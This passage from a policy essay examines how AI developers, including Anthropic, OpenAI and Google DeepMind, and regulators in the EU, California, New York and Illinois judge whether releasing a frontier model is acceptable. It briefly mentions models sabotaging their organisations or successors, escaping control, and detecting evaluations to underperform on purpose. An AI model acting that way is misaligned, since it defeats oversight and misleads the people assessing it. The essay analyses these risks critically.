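The cases are better evidence of how institutions behave. With the bomb and RHIC, the people who wanted to go ahead either estimated the danger themselves or picked the experts who did. At RHIC, nobody had agreed beforehand how much danger was too much. The influenza researchers had already made their viruses when the advisory board reviewed the work. Outsiders had the most influence where they had a formal role, as in Cambridge. Opponents of the colliders could write articles and file lawsuits, but the experiments went ahead.

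### Why AI is harder

Häggström compares the end of the Konopinski report with what OpenAI wrote about GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, added that further research was needed, and released it. The two cases are similar, but the physicists had an easier question to answer. One set of measurements could settle how nitrogen behaves, and nitrogen doesn't change. OpenAI's answer applied only to GPT-4, and the company has had to ask the question again for each more capable model.

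Repeating a risky activity creates problems even when the technology changes slowly. More powerful bombs reduced the margin of safety that physicists had calculated for the first ones. According to Johnson's 2016 article, Brookhaven upgraded RHIC and extended its programme without a new safety assessment. People lose interest in a danger after it has failed to appear a few times, which explains the omission. An AI company that releases several models a year has many more opportunities to become complacent in this way.

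Physicists could also point out that cosmic rays had been causing collisions similar to those in colliders for billions of years. Superintelligent software has no such natural precedent. Almost all particle physicists thought the danger from colliders was negligible, and most of the alarm came from outside the field, whereas some of the alarm about AI comes from the people building the systems.

The largest difference between these cases and AI deployment is commercial competition. The scientists had rivals, and some were in a hurry to publish. A delay at RHIC might have helped CERN, which was planning similar experiments. But physicists can still make most of the same discoveries if a collider starts a year late, while an AI company that waits a year may lose its customers and investors to a competitor. The company therefore has a stronger incentive to believe a reassuring estimate of the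 risk.

Public money also gave governments an easy way to intervene. In 2014, the White House could pause the influenza experiments with an announcement because the government was paying for them. Frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so withholding research grants would barely slow them down.

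## What developers' own policies say

The executives of the company that built a risky model are usually the first to decide whether to release it. Most leading developers have published rules for making that decision. Anthropic's rules are a good place to start because the company has tried both setting a fixed limit on risk and weighing risks against benefits.

### From a promise to pause to a cost-benefit test

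Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, committing to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more capable and to pause if it couldn't do so in time. The October 2024 version kept the promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Like a risk threshold, this promise applied regardless of a model's benefits, but Anthropic defined it by capabilities and safeguards instead of by a probability.

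Version 3 replaced this approach in February 2026. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, as the newest. The company now aims to make the benefits of its models exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large".

Anthropic has turned much of what used to bind it into recommendations for the whole industry. For example, it thinks that if a model could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, the developer should make "a strong argument" that the model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself, but it says of its recommendations in general that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but the goals are "not hard commitments".

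Every three to six months, the company commits to publishing a Risk Report that must include a risk-benefit determination and the reasons for it. The policy contains no formula for making this determination and no automatic consequence if the risks turn out not to be justified.

### The first determination

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February was the first under the new policy. It rated four kinds of risk:

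- The risk from models automating research was "very low".
- The risk from models sabotaging the organisations that use them was "very low but not negligible".
- The risk from models helping small groups make known chemical or biological weapons got the same rating.
- The risk from models helping better-equipped groups make new weapons was low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

Anthropic concluded that its work so far would "pass a societal cost-benefit test, by keeping our company in position" to do useful things. The formal determination is two sentences long, and the second contains an incomplete "while" clause.

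Anthropic counts only benefits beyond those the rest of the industry would provide anyway, so its list of benefits is fairly modest. It includes discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits, research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous four weeks, safety techniques that other developers can copy, and advice to policymakers.

Anthropic argues that the world is better off if it is among the companies building advanced AI, whereas Bostrom's argument depends on much longer lives. Anthropic's claim needs evidence that other companies and governments behave better because Anthropic is there, and a long list of possible cures wouldn't provide that.

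The test is also hard to fail, because if the main benefit is that Anthropic stays at the frontier, almost anything that keeps it competitive counts in favour of going ahead. The company denies that it wants to preserve its position "at all costs", but it doesn't say there what level of risk would make it give up that position.

Anthropic also admits to a danger that its ratings leave out. Its models may help rivals catch up, because rivals can train their own systems on Claude's answers or work out how Anthropic achieved something. Its commercial success may also attract more investment to the field. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it might help democracies stay ahead of authoritarian countries. Anthropic says it isn't obvious whether the overall effect is good or bad, which leaves a large gap in a cost-benefit test.

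The ratings are words, so they can't be used to calculate expected deaths. A one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone and a one in ten million chance might both seem "low", but the first means 800,000 expected deaths and the second means 800. The evidence behind a rating can also be thin. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a research group that tests frontier models, notes that Anthropic's February rating for automated research relied mainly on a survey of 16 of the company's own staff.

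### The second determination

By August, Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company had written in February that its benefits section might become "more load-bearing" if risks rose, so the change was a first small test of how it weighs benefits against risks.

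In its August risk report, Anthropic again found that its continued development passed a cost-benefit test. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the full 186-page document, the listed benefits included Anthropic's delay in releasing one powerful model, its refusal to allow certain military and surveillance uses, its support for some state safety laws and its publication of embarrassing mistakes. Mowshowitz saw some merit in several of these claimed benefits, but he responded to the overall finding with "They would think that," and added that the company obviously can't be objective about it.

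The August report does give numbers for one danger, a pathogen much worse than COVID-19. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the chance that a given well-resourced group tries to make one at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody then uses or releases the result at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Mowshowitz reports an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten such groups would give.

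If the pathogen killed 100 million people, that range would mean between 5,000 and two million expected deaths per decade. Mowshowitz thinks even the top of the range is too low. A risk-benefit determination also requires knowing how much of this danger is due to Anthropic's models, which is harder to estimate than any of the other numbers.

### Who signs

Experts at Anthropic draft each Risk Report and collect comments from colleagues. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and what to do about deployment. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members hold no shares in the company and can choose most of its directors.

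The exception is a decision that depends heavily on marginal risk, for which the board and the trust must both approve the report. This is a sensible safeguard for the least comfortable kind of argument. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer is one of the two people who could otherwise decide without that approval, and also interprets the policy, which includes helping to determine whether the exception applies. The two don't need the approval as long as they rate the absolute risk as low.

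Outside reviewers have less power. They must be experts with no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships there, and the trust has to approve the choice. They see an almost complete version of the report and publish their criticisms, but they can't stop anything. A full outside review is compulsory only if a model has passed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The trust can also ask for one, though it didn't for the August report, according to Mowshowitz. (METR reviewed one section anyway, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.)

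Anthropic's independence rules apply to its reviewers, who only advise, and not to the chief executive, who decides and has a large stake in the company. In medical research, such rules apply to the committee that can reject a study.

Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each release, and much of each report covers models that people are already using. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model it uses only internally, it has 30 days to do so after concluding that the model could pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it was using a stronger model, "Model 2", which it didn't plan to release. Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from some kinds of misuse, but internal use is still deployment, and sabotage by a model working on its own successors is one of the dangers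 Anthropic worries about most.

Anthropic's employees arguably have more say than anyone outside the company. At least 200 of them get the complete report, and all staff with ordinary clearance get a nearly complete one. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep them from raising safety concerns. These measures give a limited right to contest decisions to people who mostly chose to work there.

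### Rules the company can rewrite

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July 2026, and some of the revisions strengthened oversight. The late April version, for example, gave the trust its powers over outside review (Anthropic, 2026).

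Other revisions changed the thresholds. February's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.0, applied its threshold for new biological weapons to a model that could "significantly help" a well-equipped team make something far worse than COVID-19. The threshold is now harder to meet in one respect, because the model must be able to replace scarce expert knowledge, but easier in another, because the weapon need only be about as bad as COVID-19.

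Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research in July. It decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI progress would otherwise have slowed to half its usual speed, but AI systems working alongside human researchers brought it back to normal. Anthropic wants to detect runaway acceleration, and progress in this example isn't accelerating. That is a reasonable argument, but it means AI could begin doing much of the research without crossing the threshold.

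Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger even if their rules didn't strictly cover it. If he is right, the rules show what these companies worry about, but the public has to trust their executives to decide how to respond.

### When each company adds only a little

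The marginal-risk argument depends on what kind of disaster a model might cause. Suppose six companies have equally capable models, and terrorists need just one of them, no matter which, to build a weapon. The chance of an attack this year is 6% if at least one model is available and zero if none is. Each company can truthfully say that its own release adds no risk, since the terrorists could use one of the other five models, even though the six releases together raise the chance of an attack from zero to 6%.

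In the second case, each company's model has its own independent 1% chance of escaping control and causing a catastrophe. The total risk is

1 − 0.99<sup>6</sup> ≈ 5.9%,

almost the same as before. But if one company withdrew, the total would fall to 4.9%, so its marginal risk is nearly the full 1%. The argument is therefore a much better excuse for misuse, where attackers can shop around, than for losing control of the company's own system.

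Benefits should be measured at the margin too, just as risks are. If any of the six models could help discover a drug, the sixth company adds as little to the supply of drugs as it does to the supply of weapons. A developer that compared its marginal risk with the total benefits of AI would make its deployment look better than it is. Anthropic avoids this in its February report by counting only the benefits it adds itself.

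Anthropic also promises to admit when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. In February it defined absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. In the terrorist example that would be 6%, so the company couldn't report only a marginal risk of zero. But the actual industry's risk may differ from the risk under this definition. Suppose Anthropic's risk of losing control is 1% and each of its five rivals' is 3%. Six developers like Anthropic would create a total risk of 5.9%, but the total risk people actually face would be 15%.

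### The case for staying in the race

Anthropic can defend not promising an unconditional pause on the grounds that the danger depends on what all developers do, and a pause by one doesn't stop the others. This is a better defence than saying that everyone else is doing it. If Anthropic paused alone, its customers, investors and researchers could move to companies that take fewer precautions. It would also lose access to the most capable models, which it needs for some of its safety research, and the chance to show that precautions are affordable. Then "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and an unconditional promise to pause would have made the world more dangerous.

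To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each of five careless rivals has a 2% chance. If the company has no influence on its rivals, the total risk is about 10.5% with it in the race and 9.6% without it. If its example, research and lobbying reduce each rival's risk by a tenth, to 1.8%, the total with it in the race is also about 9.6%. If it has any more influence than that, the total risk is lower if it stays, even though it could cause a catastrophe itself.

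A reduction of a tenth is plausible. Anthropic says that methods it developed for training and testing models are now widely used. But if competition from the careful company makes its rivals hurry and raises each rival's risk by a tenth, the total rises to 11.4%. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's lead is clearly making OpenAI push harder. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to know which is larger.

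The other problem with the defence is that every company can use it. If all six believe they are the careful one, all six stay, and none has a reason to leave first. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. The usual solution is a rule that applies to everybody. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, which implies that leaving the judgement to its own executives is second best. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to test their most capable models, engage outside evaluators and answer to the government.

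In the meantime, the developer has made some promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is under control, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

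Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous situation. The promises also don't help much when Anthropic lacks the information to tell how far ahead it is, which it expects to happen often. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and an April revision made clear that it is free to do so, whereas the old policy would have required it to pause.

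Anthropic wrote in February, and again in July, that the situation it fears, where one company pauses while others continue, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the stricter promise because keeping it might become harmful. This may have been wise, since a promise does little if everyone expects the company to break it under pressure. But Anthropic could have written a narrower exception, as OpenAI already had.

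### What other developers promise

Developers revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each edition.

| | Are benefits weighed? | How is risk judged? | Who decides? | Can an outsider block release? | Are affected people asked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Yes, in a written determination | Both absolutely and marginally | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus board and trust if marginal risk is central | No, unless you count the trust | No |
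| OpenAI (April 2025) | Not in the main test | By capability levels, with an exception if a rival releases a dangerous model | Chief executive or a delegate, though the board can reverse the decision | No | No |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Not in the main test | By capability levels | An internal governance body | No | No |
| Meta (February 2025) | Yes, alongside risks | Mostly marginally | Senior managers | No | No |
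| xAI (August 2025) | Not in its numerical tests | By scores on set tests | The company | No | No |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is closer to Anthropic's old policy. If a model reaches a "High" level of capability in an area such as biology or hacking, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deploying it. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The chief executive, or a person he designates, decides what "sufficiently" means after advice from an internal safety group.

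The exception lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar ones. OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, say publicly that it is relaxing its safeguards, judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. These are good conditions, and unlike Anthropic's change, the exception can't apply before a rival has released a dangerous system. But it lets the least careful company set the minimum for everybody else.

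Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a written safety case when a model reaches certain critical capability levels, and an internal body must find it adequate before general release. The September 2025 edition extended such reviews to some large internal deployments. According to the February 2025 edition, Google's adherence might depend on whether other developers adopted similar rules, which is a brief version of Anthropic's collective-action argument.

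In its framework, Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios, and wouldn't release one that would significantly help somebody carry out such a scenario. It also made a looser commitment to consider benefits as well as risks. The first rule is partly about marginal risk, since a model presumably no longer "uniquely" enables a scenario once somebody else's model can do the same thing.

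xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came closest to a numerical threshold. To deploy a model, it wanted a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A model that lied 49% of the time would pass. An exact limit makes it easy to see whether the company has kept its word, but here it doesn't seem to tell anybody much about the chance of a catastrophe.

(Microsoft's draft code of conduct, from September 2026, is a different sort of document. It covers how models should behave, for example by putting human control ahead of finishing a task, and not how the company should weigh the risk of releasing them.)

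### Promises of great benefits

Executives describe much larger benefits in essays and interviews than companies do in their risk reports. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He wrote mostly about the dangers in "The Adolescence of Technology" (2026), but argued that stopping or substantially slowing the technology isn't feasible because other companies and authoritarian countries would carry on.

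In 2025 Amodei also put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%. His estimate is about where the technology is heading, while his company's "low" ratings are about its current models, so the two don't contradict each other. But most people would want to know both before agreeing to anything, and the formal determination covers only the current models. If Anthropic's work brings more dangerous systems closer, some of the 25% belongs in its calculation too.

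The essays are not binding. Employees can report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic has promised to have a third party check about once a year that it follows the policy's main procedures, but there is no equivalent for a prediction about curing diseases. The essays still matter because they contain the net-benefit argument that the public is most likely to hear, while the written determination makes the narrower claim that Anthropic's presence improves the industry.

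Some of the benefits have already arrived. Anthropic's Public Benefit Report (2026) describes how the World Health Organization's Africa office used Claude during an Ebola outbreak to write situation reports in under an hour instead of up to a day. Security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith".

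These examples are more useful than predictions, but they show total benefits, some of which a rival's model might have provided anyway. The software example also shows that benefits and risks can come from the same ability, since a model that finds flaws for the people who fix them can also find them for attackers.

Anthropic presented its plan to sell shares to the public as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, according to the Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). In its filing for the sale, the company also warned that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. If raising money counts as a safety measure, almost any successful business decision could count as one too.

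### What companies have asked the public

Several developers have experimented with public input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. Researchers trained a small model on the public's version and found that it was about as capable as one trained on the company's and showed less social bias. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules it used to train Claude.

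In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025, it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge chatbot answers, and changed parts of its written guidelines where their judgments differed from its own. Meta worked with Stanford University on a forum in which about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave.

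More recently, Anthropic asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Many said they wanted more time for life outside work. But all the respondents already used the product, and the company can't infer from their hopes what risk they would accept to fulfil them.

All of these projects were about how models should behave or what people want from them, and none let the participants decide whether to release a model. The companies also chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt, so the participants were advisers, like the people at town halls held before an emergency medical trial.

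The projects do weaken the excuse that asking the public is impractical. A company that can collect 38,000 votes on how a chatbot should behave could show a similar panel its risk report, including the parts its reviewers dispute, and ask whether it should release the model. A thousand Americans couldn't give permission for everyone else, but if they said no, the company would have to explain publicly why it was going ahead.

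## What laws and regulators ask for

A company can't rewrite the law as it can its own safety policy. Governments have regulated dangerous products for more than a century, with differing requirements. Some rules require only disclosure, meaning a company must publish what it knows. Others set a risk threshold, require that benefits be weighed against risks, require approval before sale, or give the public a part in the decision. Regulators of older dangers usually combine several of these requirements, while AI law still relies mainly on disclosure.

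### How regulators treat other dangers

In the United States, cost-benefit analysis is the standard test for new regulations. Under a 1993 executive order, federal agencies should adopt a rule only if they conclude its benefits justify its costs. They value preventing one death at around $13 million. Suppose a safety rule would cost AI developers and their customers $10 billion a year. At $13 million each, the lives of all 340 million Americans are worth about $4.4 quadrillion, so the rule would justify its cost if it reduced the yearly chance of everyone in the country dying by at least 1 in 440,000.

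This is a break-even calculation, which homeland security officials have used for anti-terrorism rules because nobody could estimate the chance of an attack. It can be done without knowing the probability of disaster, but somebody still has to judge whether the rule would reduce that probability enough to break even.

The analysis applies to the rule, not the product. A company may sell what it likes until an agency shows that a restriction is worth having, so the burden of proof falls on the people who want precautions. The public can advise on a proposed rule but doesn't decide it. Agencies must normally publish the proposal, accept comments from anyone and answer the important ones, and a court can strike down the rule if they don't.

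British safety law puts more of the burden on the company. In 1949 the Court of Appeal ruled on the death of a miner named Edwards, who was killed when part of an unsupported roadway fell on him. It held that a mine owner must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An owner therefore can't leave out a precaution just because it costs slightly more than it is worth. This became the rule that risks must be **as low as reasonably practicable**, or ALARP.

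The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, added limits in 2001. It normally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable, whatever the benefits, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. ALARP applies to risks in between. The hypothetical release from earlier sections, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, would expose each person to ten times the upper limit, so it would fail even if it added a decade to every life.

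Limits on individual risk don't account for the possibility that everybody might die at once. The regulator therefore has a separate guideline that an accident killing 50 people should happen less than once in 5,000 years. If the limit on expected deaths per year stayed the same for larger accidents, the highest acceptable yearly chance of killing all 68 million people in Britain would be about one in seven billion. That is nearly 700,000 times stricter than the individual limit, so a regulator that wanted a threshold for AI would first have to decide whether to base it on individual risk or on the risk of large accidents.

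The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted **safety goals** in 1986, after several years of public comment and a trial period. Under these goals, a nuclear plant should raise its neighbours' existing risks of accidental death and of death from cancer by no more than 0.1% each. A supporting target limits severe damage to a reactor's core to once in 10,000 years of operation. Worldwide, five large power reactors have at least partly melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Most of them were outside the United States, but the comparison shows that a numerical goal can be checked against experience when there are hundreds of reactors and people survive the accidents.

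Nuclear regulation includes procedural requirements as well as numerical ones. An American plant needs a licence, and people whose interests it may affect can ask for a hearing. In Britain, the government must also decide that the benefits of a new type of reactor outweigh the harm to health from its radiation. Ministers decided this for two designs in 2010, and Parliament approved the decisions. Radiation doses must also stay within set limits, however large the benefit.

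**Drug approval** requires regulators to weigh a drug's benefits against its risks and give permission before it is sold. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. Congress then required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety, but an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time. Since 1962, when Congress changed the law after the thalidomide disaster, manufacturers have had to show that a drug works and wait for the FDA to approve it.

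FDA reviewers consider how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, how good the evidence is and how well doctors can control the risks. A drug that kills one patient in 100 may be acceptable for a deadly cancer but not for hay fever. This reasoning is a net-benefit argument, but an official with no stake in the company has to accept it, and each patient can still refuse the drug. The reviewers also have results from trials on people who agreed to take part, but nobody can run such a trial to find out how often a superintelligence takes over.

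### Europe: acceptable by the company's own criteria

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Roughly, these are risks of large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society that come from the models' advanced capabilities. The law presumes a model is advanced enough if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

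Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that this definition is vague and too narrow, because weaker models can also cause widespread harm if many institutions depend on them. They also report a constitutional lawyer's worry that such a vague concept leaves political choices to regulators and companies, with less democratic backing than the equivalent rules in finance.

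The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, details how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary, so companies can meet their obligations another way. A developer that signs it agrees to go ahead with a model only if the model's systemic risks are "acceptable" under criteria that the developer writes.

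For biological weapons, for example, a developer might define three levels of danger: a model that helps beginners find information, one that helps them make a known pathogen, and one that helps experts design a new one. It would describe the safeguards needed at each level and explain why they make the risk acceptable. It would then test the model and leave a safety margin in case the tests underestimated it or someone got around the safeguards. If the risk wasn't acceptable, the developer would have to hold back the model, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment.

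No step in this procedure involves estimating how many medicines the model might help discover. The code mentions beneficial capabilities mainly to encourage safeguards that preserve them, such as blocking weapons research without blocking ordinary biology. The procedure is therefore closer to a risk threshold than to a net-benefit test. A developer that thinks its model will do a lot of good could still choose lenient criteria, and it may express the risk in words such as "moderate" instead of numbers.

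The code allows one kind of marginal-risk argument. A developer can skip the code's security measures, which guard against theft of the model, if a more capable model is already free to download. This is sensible, since a thief would gain little, but it means one company can relax the rules for others by publishing a model.

Developers don't need approval from the Commission's AI Office to release a model, but they must give the office their full justification by the time of release. They can send it up to 15 working days after release if they provide an interim report and the office thinks they are acting in good faith. The Commission's enforcement powers, including recalls, began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but a recall can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

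The code makes public involvement optional. It lists lay interviews and community consultations, alongside web searches and literature reviews, as ways to gather information about a risk. Developers must also state whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to proceed, but a developer can comply by stating that no outsiders do.

### Proportionality protects the company

EU law weighs burdens against benefits, but it applies this test to the regulator's actions. Under the principle of proportionality, a measure must be suitable for its purpose and necessary, meaning that nothing less restrictive would work as well, and its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, apply this principle to the tests that the AI Office can demand. Several of them work there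 but wrote in a personal capacity.

Their example is the risk that criminals use a model to find unknown flaws in software. A cheap test, HonestCyberEval, shows the model which parts of a program contain planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed on real software, so the regulator could stop there. If the model passes, the regulator could require BountyBench, which is more realistic but harder to set up, or CyberGym, which covers more flaws and seems to cost the most. Testing would continue until the evaluators were confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

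This is a reasonable way to avoid wasting money, but it assumes that the model performs as well as it can on the cheap test. The EU code gives the example of a model that detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. Such a model could fail the cheap test and never be given the others, so a regulator would need separate evidence that the result reflected its full ability.

Mougan and colleagues recognise that there is no settled method for comparing how much different tests reveal, or for weighing that against their burden. They add that the precautionary principle, which also binds EU authorities, supports continued testing when the risk is unclear. Both principles limit what officials may ask of a developer, but neither sets how much risk the developer may impose.

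### Three American states

California's legislature tried a stricter approach in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and set up an expert group, whose recommendations led to SB 53 in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls the new law a "weaker sequel", and an analysis for the California State Assembly describes it as a "light-touch approach" based on transparency.

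The law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing such risks, and must publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases a new model. About every three months, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

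SB 53 doesn't require the risk to be acceptable. The legislature's findings mention balancing AI's benefits against its risks, but only as advice for policymakers. The law lets each company set the standards in its own framework, so a framework that lets benefits outweigh a catastrophic risk appears to be legal as long as the company publishes and follows it. A company is also less likely to violate its framework if the framework commits it to little.

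One clause is stricter about marginal risk than most developers' own policies. It excludes information from a model from catastrophic risk only if the information is already public in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same dangerous instructions, but not a rival's chatbot.

New York made a similar retreat. The RAISE bill, as introduced in the State Assembly, required yearly independent audits and banned large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a later version in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".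 Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies much of SB 53. It contains neither the ban nor the audits. Large developers must register before they deploy a model in the state, but registration covers the company's ownership and contact details, not the model's safety. They must report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

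The penalties also shrank. For a first violation, the original bill allowed a fine of up to 5% of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, which would be $50 million for a developer that had spent $1 billion. The final law caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

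The deleted ban might have allowed developers to make the net-benefit argument in court. In American negligence law, whether a risk is unreasonable often depends on how useful the activity is. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. A developer accused of creating an unreasonable risk could have argued that its model might cure diseases. But a judge would then have weighed the benefits against the risk after hearing evidence from both sides, whereas now the company can do this by itself.

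Illinois restored the audits in SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026, making it the first state law of its kind to require independent yearly audits. The audits start in 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk towards demonstrating that its methods work as intended.

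The Illinois audits partly answer a complaint about SB 53 in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), which argues that, without checks, enforcement depends on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. But according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditors assess whether a company has complied with the law's requirements for its framework, so a company whose framework tolerates a 5% chance of catastrophe could pass by following it.

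Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three similar state laws work as a national standard in practice, because developers operate in all three states. If so, three legislatures have set rules for the whole country, though none of them has decided how much risk is too much.

| | Must the risk be acceptable? | Can benefits offset a catastrophic risk? | Does anyone approve a release? | What can the public do? |
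|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes, by the developer's own criteria | No provision for it | No, but the Commission can order a recall | Answer questions, if the developer asks any |
| California SB 53 | Not by law | Yes, if the company's framework allows it | No | Read reports, contact the developer, report incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | Not by law | Yes, if the company's framework allows it | No, though large developers must register | The same as in California |
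| Illinois SB 315 | Not by law, but auditors check compliance | Yes, if the company's framework allows it | No | Read the published reports |

The California and New York laws give the public modest rights. Developers must provide a way for people to contact them. Anyone may report a critical incident, but officials only have to review reports from developers. Incident reports are exempt from freedom of information laws. The New York and Illinois laws don't give people a right to sue over violations, so someone who thinks a company has broken either law has to persuade the attorney general to act.

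### The missing number

None of these laws sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, find the same gap in every major AI framework they examine, and contrast it with aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. They propose that a public authority should make the value judgement of what probability of failure is acceptable, and that engineers should then measure whether a system stays within that limit.

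A developer currently decides how much risk is acceptable and also estimates the risk of its own model, so it can adjust either one. Separating the two is a good idea, because with a public limit on acceptable risk, the developer could adjust only the estimate.

Catastrophic AI risk is much harder to measure. Levy and Perl's method estimates how often a system gets the answer wrong after small random changes to its input. They demonstrate it on an automatic braking system, where random changes to a photograph of a road may reveal a lot about braking. But random changes to a question wouldn't reveal whether a chatbot was planning a takeover. The method also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, and its statistical assumptions don't hold for every kind of system.

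Levy and Perl also note that no commercial aircraft is known to have crashed because of a failure in software certified under aviation's main software standard. But in 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what its designers had specified. Certification can show that a system meets its specification without revealing a mistake in the specification.

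### Bills in Congress

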